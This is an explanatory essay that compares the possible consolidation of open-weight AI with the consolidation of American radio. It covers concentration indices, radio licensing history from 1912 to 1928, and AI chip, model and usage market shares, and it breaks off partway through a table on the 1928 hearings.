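# Will open AI consolidate as radio did? Licensing, scarcity, standards and incumbents compared

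## What it means for an open field to consolidate, and radio's story in brief

An industry consolidates when it goes from many independent suppliers to a few, or comes to depend on a few of them. American radio is one of the best-known cases. Before the First World War, thousands of hobbyists, most of them boys and young men, ran home-built transmitters, and in 1922 shops, churches, newspapers and universities opened broadcasting stations by the hundred. By the mid-1930s nobody could transmit without a government licence, and two companies, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), led the industry.

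Artificial intelligence at the end of 2026 looks a little like radio in 1922. Many companies, universities and volunteers train or adapt AI models, and a good number publish them for anyone to download. People who like this openness and people who fear it both cite radio when they argue about how long it can last. The comparison raises the question of whether AI will narrow to a few suppliers as radio did, and the separate question of whether anyone could know that beforehand.

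Whether open AI consolidates matters to ordinary users because it affects what alternatives they have. Someone who downloads a model can run it on her own computer, keep her documents at home and use the same version for years. If she uses a model on a company's servers instead, she has to accept the company's price, rules and choice of version, and her main protection is being able to switch to a rival. Developers who build products on other people's models face the same risks, and their livelihoods depend on those products. Governments have mixed interests. A handful of suppliers is easier to inspect and regulate, but a state that depends on two or three firms, perhaps foreign ones, has little leverage when they raise prices or withdraw. Governments also can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, which may be good or bad depending on what the model can do.

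### Open and decentralised are different things

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set the weights by training, a long and expensive computation over huge amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may keep the training data and code private, in which case outsiders can use and adapt the model but can't recreate it from scratch. The developer may also attach terms of use to the download. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. Meta's Llama family and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek made open-weight models widely known.

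A model's openness depends on how its developer released it, while a field's decentralisation depends on how many independent suppliers it has. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose one company trained every capable model in the world and published all the weights. Everyone would have open models but no other source for the next one. If the company stopped publishing, the old copies would keep working but slowly fall behind. Now suppose that twenty companies of similar size each kept their models closed. Customers could switch between them at any time but could never hold a copy, and if one company shut down, they would lose access to its model.

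In early radio, magazine articles served as something like published weights. Hobby papers printed full instructions for building a transmitter, which amateurs with basic equipment could follow. In *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, the historian Thomas H. White cites a 1917 judgement that one such article, from a 1902 *Scientific American* supplement, had done more than anything else to introduce amateur radio in the United States. The freedom to copy designs did not prevent radio from consolidating later, because a transmitter also needs a frequency on which other people can hear it, and a station needs something to broadcast.

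### Measuring concentration, one layer at a time

The AI supply chain has several layers: chips, the data centres that house them, model training, the hosting of finished models for customers, and the applications people use. Consolidation means a lasting fall in the number of independent suppliers at a specified layer, or a lasting rise in the market share of its largest few. The layer matters because the answer can differ between layers. For example, a hundred firms might host the same open-weight model and compete fiercely on price, while all renting machines from the same three data-centre owners.

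Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each supplier's share of the market as a percentage, square it, and add the squares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Ten equal firms have 10 percent each, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Because shares are squared, the firm with 40 percent accounts for more than half of the four-firm total, whereas a plain count would weight all four firms equally. The score is easier to picture as the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is 10,000 divided by the index, or about 3.3 for the four-firm market.

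In the United States, a market counts as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The threshold comes from *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023. It falls between a market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, and one of six, which scores 1,667. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it leaves a market above the threshold and raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut the presumption. When firms with market shares of *a* and *b* percent combine, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*, so a firm with 20 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds 200 points.

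The threshold is partly a matter of policy. American guidelines used 1,800 from 1982, the agencies raised it in 2010, and they returned to 1,800 in 2023 because they judged that it better matched the law and the risk to competition. The 2023 guidelines stayed in effect after the administration changed. The law firm Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* reports that the next Federal Trade Commission chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept them as the framework for his agency's reviews, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practitioners, describes them as still shaping enforcement.

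An industry can concentrate without mergers, as weak firms close and strong ones grow, so the merger-review threshold of 1,800 is only a reference point here. The index also depends on whether market share is measured by revenue or by use. Running an open-weight model on a private machine produces no sale and often no record, so an index based on revenue will make AI look more concentrated than one based on use, by an amount that nobody can measure well.

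### Radio from the amateurs to the networks

Anyone could transmit in the United States before December 1912. Hobbyists sent Morse code from home-made sets, and a 1910 estimate put at least 800 amateur stations in Chicago alone. The Navy complained of interference, and the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 added momentum to plans for a law. The Radio Act of August 1912 required a licence and, as White recounts, restricted most amateurs to a wavelength of 200 metres, which had a limited range. The hobby still grew, to 13,581 operators by 1917, according to Carole E. Scott's *The History of the Radio Industry in the United States to 1940*.

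On 6 April 1917, as the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson signed an order closing most stations that the government did not need. The amateurs returned in 1919.

Broadcasting, or sending sound programmes to anyone who wants to listen, took off after the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh in November 1920. Rules of December 1921 reserved broadcasting for a special class of station, and White notes on the website United States Early Radio History that the government explicitly barred amateurs from sending entertainment early in 1922. Even so, the number of authorised stations rose from 67 in March 1922 to over 500 by the end of the year, according to White's *Broadcasting Becomes Widespread (1922-1923)*.

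The Commerce Department had been assigning wavelengths and hours on doubtful legal authority, and in 1926 a federal court ruled that it had none. Stations then chose their own frequencies and power. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations. According to *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet for soldiers, the commission faced 732 stations on 90 channels.

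Networks grew in the same years. A network, or chain, was a group of stations that carried the same programme at the same time over leased telephone lines. NBC began in 1926 with 19 stations, and the company that became CBS went on the air in 1927 with 16. In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over from the Radio Commission. That year, 60 percent of households had a radio. At the end of the year NBC had 86 stations and CBS had 97, according to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). Together these stations made up 31 percent of all licensed stations.

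### Which part of radio consolidated

Thirty-one percent seems short of dominance, and the fall in the number of independent stations was temporary. Scott reproduces a yearly count that shows 681 stations in 1927, 583 in 1934 and 765 in 1940, so radio lost about a seventh of its stations and then more than made up the loss.

The networks' share of stations, by contrast, grew. NBC and CBS outlets together made up 9 percent of licensed stations at the end of 1927, 31 percent at the end of 1934 and 40 percent at the end of 1940, adding up the Federal Communications Commission's yearly figures. These percentages understate the networks' reach, because the two companies had signed up most of the powerful stations. The commission's fullest figures are for 1938, four years after accounts of radio's consolidation usually end. By then, 50 of the country's 52 clear-channel stations, the powerful ones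 that served wide areas, belonged to an NBC or CBS network, and the two networks' stations had over 85 percent of the nation's night-time transmitting power. The networks and the stations they owned or operated took more than half of the industry's revenue from selling airtime. The 310 stations with no national network lost money as a group.

The Federal Communications Commission gathered these figures for an inquiry into the networks' power, so it had reason to present them starkly. Even allowing for that, stations were far less concentrated than networks. In 1938 NBC and CBS owned or operated only 23 of 660 commercial stations, and a market of 660 separate stations of equal size would score about 15 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Among the three national networks, NBC and CBS had nearly 96 percent of net airtime sales and Mutual had the rest. That gives an index of at least about 4,600,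 the score if NBC and CBS had equal shares.

Open AI could therefore consolidate as radio did even if small developers survived. Hundreds of groups could go on training and publishing models, as hundreds of local stations went on broadcasting, while most of the use and money passed through two or three companies at one layer. A count of models or developers would not show this consolidation.

Counts of early radio are unreliable. Scott gives 322 licensed amateur operators in 1913, while *Unleash The Amateurs*, a popular history in the magazine Make:, gives more than 5,000 licensed amateur and private stations after the first full year of the 1912 law. The two may be counting different things, or the same thing at different points in the year. Claims about how far radio narrowed depend on the size of the peak, and they often start from a peak that nobody measured carefully. Anyone tracking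 AI this way would do well to decide first what to count.

### What a prediction has to contain

The claim that AI will *predictably* consolidate is stronger than the claim that it will consolidate, because it requires three things to be available beforehand.

A forecast that open AI will consolidate as radio did needs a cause, a time scale and an outcome that could turn out false. "AI is like radio" does not name a cause, because a resemblance between two industries does not act on either of them. Radio does not supply an obvious time scale either. The year 1934 came twenty-two years after the first licensing law, fourteen after KDKA and only eight after the founding of NBC, so a forecaster can get very different speeds by choosing a different starting date. "In the end a few big firms will dominate" can never turn out false, because it sets no deadline.

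One claim that would pass is that if the United States requires official approval before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models publicly available at the time), the number of independent developers who publish such weights will fall by half within three years. This could be wrong if the government approves every applicant or developers abroad fill the gap. The claim is also limited because it doesn't cover whether the United States will adopt the requirement, but a conditional forecast that holds up is more useful than an unconditional one based on a feeling.

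Probably nobody in 1922 would have passed this test for radio. Of the roughly 500 stations then on the air, Scott attributes about a quarter to radio-related firms, another quarter to other businesses such as shops, hotels and newspapers, and 40 percent to schools, clubs, churches, civic groups and public bodies. Few of them sold advertising, but by 1930 nine stations in ten did, and national advertisers had become the networks' main customers. A forecaster would have had to predict this change, and the American Historical Association pamphlet, written when the commercial system was well established, concedes that people did not clearly foresee it in the early days.

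Ethan Zuckerman points out in *Building a more honest internet* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built three distinct systems around radio, so the technology alone did not determine the outcome. If the outcome depended on each country's choices and conditions, a forecast for AI has to rest on what those were and whether they are present again.

Between 1919 and 1927 the United States acquired a patent alliance, a broadcasting boom, a shortage of frequencies, the first networks, on-air advertising and a new licensing law. Because these possible causes of consolidation overlapped, we cannot tell from the American case alone how much each contributed. We can still ask how each one worked in radio, whether AI has an equivalent, and what would follow if it does.

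The list has five causes. Licensing came first, since the government decided who could transmit after 1912 and much more than that after 1927. For AI, the question is whether a state can license something that people copy as a file. Scarcity was closely tied to licensing, because 732 stations could not each have their own channel when there were only 90. Computing power is the usual candidate for AI's equivalent of spectrum, but unlike spectrum, its supply can grow as factories make more chips.

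Patents and technical connections also shaped who could compete. The Radio Corporation of America, formed in 1919, was central to agreements in which the big electrical manufacturers shared their patents and divided the equipment market. The networks that followed could not exist without the telephone company's long-distance lines. The fourth cause is money. Listeners did not pay for broadcasts, so somebody else had to. A developer who gives away a model that was expensive to train has the same problem.

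The last is the influence of established firms on the rules that govern them. Herbert Hoover, who oversaw radio as Commerce Secretary, said in 1924 that it was probably the only industry in the country unanimously in favour of its own regulation. Scott suspects the industry wanted both to stop stations from drowning one another out and to keep their number small enough to guarantee a profit.

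## How concentrated AI is at the end of 2026

AI, like radio in the 1930s, has many competitors at some layers and few at others. The latest complete hardware shares are for the end of 2025, while figures on models and their use run to November 2026.

### Chips, data centres and frontier laboratories

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips. To compare different makers' chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of simple (8-bit) operations per second by that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The unit is rough because a chip's real speed depends on the job.

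In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the total for five designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Leading AI companies*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Unless Nvidia's shipments have also roughly doubled since the end of 2025, its proportional lead over Google has shrunk.

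A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Epoch estimates reposted by longform.social. Epoch AI calculated that these five companies together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent, and their share has been falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

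OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore rents Anthropic the hardware it needs while competing with it for customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The middle estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. The ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI.

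Together, the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, under a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The rest went to advertising systems, cloud customers and smaller developers, among others. Chinese companies owned about a million in total, roughly as many as Meta's laboratory used on its own.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most studies of the gap take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that was about as good, and count the months between the two releases. They define "as good" differently, and their estimates range from about three to ten months.

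Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. For the period since January 2026, it measured a gap of four months and 8 points, about the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

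Kimi K2.6, one of the models in Epoch's table, shows how the counting works. The Chinese company Moonshot published its weights on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, came out five months earlier, on 18 November. But Kimi's score has an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, and the top of that range is above GPT-5.5's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October. The change may be noise, because Tech Jacks Solutions gives the uncertainty range around the 8-point gap as 7 to 11, which includes the earlier figure.

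yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same idea to another general score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In mid-June 2026 the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched a closed model released 3.4 months before. This is easy to misread as the time an open model would need to reach the top. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. How long open models will take to cover those nine points will be known only when one does it.

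Open models are further behind closed ones on computer security. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested the skills an attacker would need. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a security version of Epoch's own index. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

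The longest estimates of the lag between closed and open models come from a comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026. Each benchmark is divided into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and the lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 crossings, the lag was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private ones.

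Much of the disagreement between these numbers comes from the tests. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The 17-benchmark comparison suggests that open developers may guard against this less carefully, or aim at the tests more. It also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the gap on real work is wider than on any test, because large closed laboratories have more customers and more varied data to learn from.

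Some errors could instead exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck. The AI Security Institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

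The studies also disagree about the trend. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's data, it was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. The security institute found the gap narrowing, and Epoch AI found it widening a little. The size of the gap is better established than its direction. Since late 2024, the best open models have been somewhere between two and ten months behind.

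All of these studies measure the gap from the date a closed model is released. Companies finish models before they release them and keep some for internal use, so the best closed model in existence is usually better than the best one on sale. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that. The public gap is four months and the true gap is six. Users choosing between products need the public gap, but the true gap is better for judging who leads in research or how long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes freely available. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would shorten their distance from American rivals, but the public can't use those models.

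### Who publishes open weights

Chinese laboratories now publish most of the leading open-weight models. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, in which Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the site, more than American ones. Hugging Face is the largest public library of AI models, with nearly three million of them. A download counts the same whether someone tries the model once or uses it to serve a million customers, so the figure measures interest better than use.

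American companies also publish weights, but usually not those of their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open model scores about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Qwen3-235B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released the month before, scores nearly 146. Google's Gemma 4 comes with restrictive terms of use. Meta, the maker of Llama, offered its April 2026 model Muse Spark only through an API. Not all Chinese models are open either, since Alibaba did not release the weights of its large Qwen3-Max.

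Few companies compete at the top of this layer. Of 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 improved on every open model before them. The recurring names are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, all Chinese, so American proposals to restrict Chinese models would affect the main source of new open weights.

Those companies keep overtaking one another. Early in 2025 DeepSeek had nearly 80 percent of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. By the end of the year it had 40 percent, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi then took the lead, and models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent followed (Tunguz, June 2026). By late November 2026 two DeepSeek models had held the top two places for five weeks.

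### What one routing service can show

Most headlines about the rise of Chinese models rely on OpenRouter because it publishes its traffic, which the big AI companies mostly do not. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of the traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent within a few months of 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by April 2026 Chinese open-weight laboratories had more than half of the traffic it tracked among the leading vendors. In July the five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

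The rise continued into the autumn. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, and six Chinese models among the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) attributes about 80 trillion tokens to DeepSeek's two models, 12 trillion to Z.ai's and 10 trillion to Tencent's. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion or so went to models below ninth place, and the ranking doesn't give their nationality.

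The ARY News headline presents a share of OpenRouter's traffic as a share of "global usage". OpenRouter carries only 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and attracts people who prefer open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). The percentage is a news digest's rough estimate, but the tilt toward open models is easy to understand. Companies with an OpenAI contract and people who use ChatGPT don't need a router. OpenRouter suits developers who compare prices and switch models often. Its traffic also jumps whenever a new model comes out, because people are curious to try it. Its figures leave out open models that people run on their own machines.

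Token prices also differ enormously between models. The UK security institute calculated that one run of its network test, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the same money buys about seventy times as many tokens with DeepSeek. OpenRouter's spending figures look quite different from its token counts. In writing software, the largest category of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of the money in November and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1 percent.

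Open models' share varies widely between samples. Open-weight models had 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify in June 2026. The same month they handled nearly a third of the AI requests passing through Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, according to 龙. Among large companies buying access to models in 2025, open models had 12 percent of use and Chinese ones only 1 percent, in a survey that 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage* summarises. The samples differ in date as well as in customers, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 12 and 69 percent to the customers. The OpenRouter data are reliable evidence that developers who are free to switch, and who pay their own bills, have moved to Chinese open models in large numbers, but not that most of the world's AI use has moved with them.

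### Hosting, applications and sales

Anyone with enough machines can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so customers can often buy access to the same model from several companies. Epoch AI, for instance, tested Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 through the American hosts Fireworks and Together as well as through the models' developers. The big cloud companies sell open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosts' market shares are hard to establish, but hosting is probably the easiest part of the industry for newcomers to enter.

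OpenAI's applications serve about a billion people. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI* reports that Microsoft still dominates business software. Coding is the only application with usable market-share figures. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic had 54 percent of large companies' use of models for coding, OpenAI about 21 percent and Google about 11 percent.

Sales to large companies are similarly concentrated. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI received about 56 percent of their companies' spending on models, and the executives expected it to have 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each. However, a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and companies that size are the most likely to buy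 from the best-known supplier. Revenue figures also show concentration. A May 2026 headline in The Information was *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, a figure that excludes Google and Microsoft because they are not start-ups. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic made from AI.

### The index at each layer

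These shares are enough to compute the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and its equivalent in equal firms, for several layers.

| Layer and measure | Largest shares (percent) | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: computing power shipped, late 2025 | Nvidia 66, Google 22, AMD 5 | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| Data centres: computing power owned, end of 2025 | Google 25, Microsoft 17, Amazon 12 | 1,240 to 1,390 | 7 to 8 |
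| Frontier training: computing power used by five laboratories, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19 | 2,200 | 4.5 |
| Model sales to large companies, expected for 2026 | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | about 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Coding by large companies, 2025 | Anthropic 54, OpenAI 21, Google 11 | about 3,500 | 2.9 |
| OpenRouter tokens, one week in November 2026 | DeepSeek 38, Z.ai 6, Tencent 5 | at least 1,500 | under 7 |

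Only data centres are clearly below the American merger threshold of 1,800. Their concentration score is a range because the estimates don't cover every owner. The low figure assumes that tiny firms own the remaining 29 percent, and the high one assumes that several of the missing owners are as big as Oracle. A company renting machines has less choice than the score suggests, because Meta has no cloud business and the other owners keep an unknown part of their capacity for themselves.

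The frontier-training score depends on which laboratories are counted. If many small Chinese laboratories shared all the chips that Chinese companies own, the index would fall to about 1,650. If a single Chinese laboratory had them all, it would be about 1,850. So with China included, frontier training is close to the American threshold and may be on either side of it.

For chips, the index probably understates the concentration that buyers face. Google and Amazon put most of their own chips in their own data centres. Among the other three designers, Nvidia had 89 percent of shipments, which gives an index of about 8,000. These figures may change if Google sells more chips to outsiders. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

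The index also treats each layer as a separate market, but Google is in almost all of them. Google designs the second-most-used chips, owns the most computing power, trains and sells frontier models, and rents machines to a direct rival. Adding up the leaders at each layer would therefore overstate the number of independent companies.

Many developers of open-weight models are within a year of the frontier, and about five companies are at it. The market for the chips they use is about as concentrated as the radio networks were in 1938. Whether this amounts to consolidation depends on how these markets change. The five big owners of computing power have increased their combined share by eight percentage points in under two years, and the two leading start-ups' share of start-up revenue has also risen. But OpenAI's share of large companies' spending has been falling as Anthropic and Google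 gain, and no open-weight developer has yet held its lead for long.

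## How licences reduced the number of voices on American radio

Licensing is the best documented of the possible causes of radio's consolidation. American law required no radio licence at the start of 1912. By the end of 1928 a federal commission was setting the frequency, power and hours of every broadcasting station. The government barred only one class of owner, amateurs, from broadcasting. It gradually took wavelengths, hours and power away from others, and many of them then gave up.

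### What amateurs lost between 1912 and 1922

Before there was a radio law, amateurs sometimes dominated the air in the crowded Northeast, according to United States Early Radio History. *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) ended that by requiring a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor for anyone whose signals crossed a state border or disturbed signals from another state. Anyone who operated without one could be fined $500 and lose their apparatus.

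The licence was easy to get, but its conditions reduced the number of stations on the air. Private stations that neither carried commercial messages nor tested equipment for manufacture could not use wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power, unless the Secretary made an exception. Within five nautical miles of a naval or military station, the limit was half a kilowatt. Ships used wavelengths between 450 and 600 metres, and both professionals and amateurs believed that longer waves were better. According to Make: magazine, legislators had tried for years to get rid of the amateurs, and settled for giving them the wavelengths that nobody else wanted. In the first full year, about half of the stations thought to exist took out licences. The others had closed, carried on without permission, or never existed.

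Every licence also let the President close the station in wartime, as Wilson did in 1917. The Navy was short of trained men, so it asked the amateurs' national league for 500 operators and got them within ten days.

The third loss came early in 1922, when broadcasting was becoming popular. Without any new law, the Commerce Department added a condition to amateur licences that banned sending music, concerts, speeches, news, and weather and market reports. Amateurs could still talk to each other but could no longer broadcast to the public.

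Schools and colleges had to choose between experimenting and broadcasting. Nebraska Wesleyan University in Lincoln had sent out daily weather and news bulletins since 1914, with a break for the war. In April 1922 the department decided that the university was broadcasting rather than experimenting and ordered it to apply for a broadcasting licence. The university received the licence in May, with the call letters WCAJ and a power of only 20 watts. This account comes from Frost (1937), *Education's Own Stations*, a history of every broadcasting licence held by an American school or college, which Frost checked against the government's files. WCAJ lasted eleven years, and in that time the government applied to it nearly every measure it used to reduce the number of stations.

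### The Zenith case and the summer of 1926

Congress wrote the 1912 Act for ships and stations that sent messages to one another, without telling the Secretary of Commerce how to choose among broadcasters. In 1923 a federal appeals court held in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc.* that the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, had to license those who applied. Hoover continued to assign each station's wavelength and broadcasting hours.

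The Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer near Chicago, had a licence to broadcast for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. On four dates, including 19 December 1925, Zenith broadcast at other times and on a wavelength that an informal agreement reserved for Canadian stations, and the government prosecuted it.

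Judge Wilkerson of the federal district court ruled for Zenith in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations for licences into the Act itself and had given the Secretary no power to add more. The Act did say that a licence should state a station's hours, but Wilkerson took this to refer to the only rule about hours that Congress had written, which silenced some shore stations for the first fifteen minutes of each hour so that nearby naval stations could work. A broader reading would let the Secretary divide time between Zenith and General Electric with no standard to guide him, and that power might be unconstitutional. The Act also set a separate $100 penalty for breaking its regulations, so the government could not treat a breach as the more serious crime of operating without a licence.

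The ruling settled only one criminal charge in one district. It became national policy because the Attorney General's office advised that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for limited periods. In July 1926 Hoover's department stopped enforcing such limits, though it still had to license everyone who asked. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, point out that Hoover neither appealed nor tried to get broadcasters to cooperate voluntarily, and that the economist Thomas Hazlett suspects him of letting the confusion grow so that Congress would act. The ruling did not help amateurs, because Congress, not the Secretary, had set their 200-metre limit in the Act.

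Broadcasters' Desktop Resource's *The Great Frequency Move of 1928* recounts how stations then moved to frequencies they had not been assigned and raised their power. Many new stations also opened. WCAJ's director, the physicist J. C. Jensen, kept the station on its frequency and urged other colleges to do the same "as a matter of good citizenship." Sixteen other stations moved onto it. Few colleges joined the rush for new licences, even though anyone could have one. Frost counts ten new educational licences in 1926 and six in 1927, compared with 73 in 1922.

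### The Radio Act of 1927

In December 1926 Congress limited the length of licences and made licence holders give up any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act, signed on 23 February 1927, created the Federal Radio Commission and let it set stations' frequencies, power and hours. The commission could grant a licence for up to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and only if it found that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

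The phrase answered the objection in the Zenith case by giving the regulator a standard, but the standard was very loose, and Congress did not define it. The phrase also shifted the burden of proof to applicants, who had been entitled to a licence under the 1912 Act but had to show under the 1927 Act that the public would benefit.

Moss and Fein argue that legislators chose licensing over private ownership of frequencies largely because they feared that a few owners would dominate a medium with great political influence. If so, the law did not work as the legislators hoped, although they may well have been sincere.

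Cities and purely local stations also lost independence. The 1912 and 1927 Acts both left some room for transmissions that stayed within one state and caused no interference outside it. *Regulation Before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, 2011) describes towns that made their own radio rules in the 1920s, such as Atchison, Kansas, which outlawed needless electrical interference in 1923. But in the late 1920s federal courts held, often with little explanation, that all radio was interstate commerce. A church's weak neighbourhood station therefore needed the same federal permission as a station that half the country could hear.

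### Sixty-day licences and General Order 32

The Federal Radio Commission first met on 15 March 1927 and inherited more stations than the channels could hold. Its *Annual Report* (1927) explains that it could not buy out or condemn stations, so it looked for a plan that would avoid an unconstitutional use of arbitrary power. Its *Second Annual Report* (1928) describes what it worked out over the next eighteen months.

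The law allowed the commission to issue licences for up to three years, but those that took effect on 15 June 1927 ran for only 60 days. The commission renewed them for similar periods, then from the end of the year extended them by a month or two at a time until November 1928. It did this partly because it was overwhelmed. Two of its five members died in its first year, another resigned, and it still had a staff of only 57 in September 1928. Short terms also meant that the commission rarely needed to revoke a licence, because it could simply decline to renew one.

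Between March 1927 and June 1928, 47 stations voluntarily surrendered their licences, while the commission licensed 32 new ones, mostly in the South. Far more people wanted licences. One commissioner who toured the western states that winter met 96 of them. Thirteen portable stations, which caused interference wherever they went, had to stop on 1 July 1928, and two of them became low-power fixed stations.

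In March 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which divided licences, frequencies, hours and power equally among five zones of the country. The fourth zone, ten Midwestern states from Indiana to Kansas, had 206 stations, while no other zone had more than 134. The commission then issued General Order 32, which required 164 stations whose usefulness it doubted to show that their continued operation would serve the public interest. Of these, 91 were in the fourth zone.

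Hearings opened in Washington on 9 July and went on for two weeks, often until late in the evening. About 110 stations appeared and some 14 sent sworn statements. The outcome was as follows:

| Result for the 164 stations | Number |
|---|---|
| No adverse action | 81 |
| Substantial cut in power | 12 |
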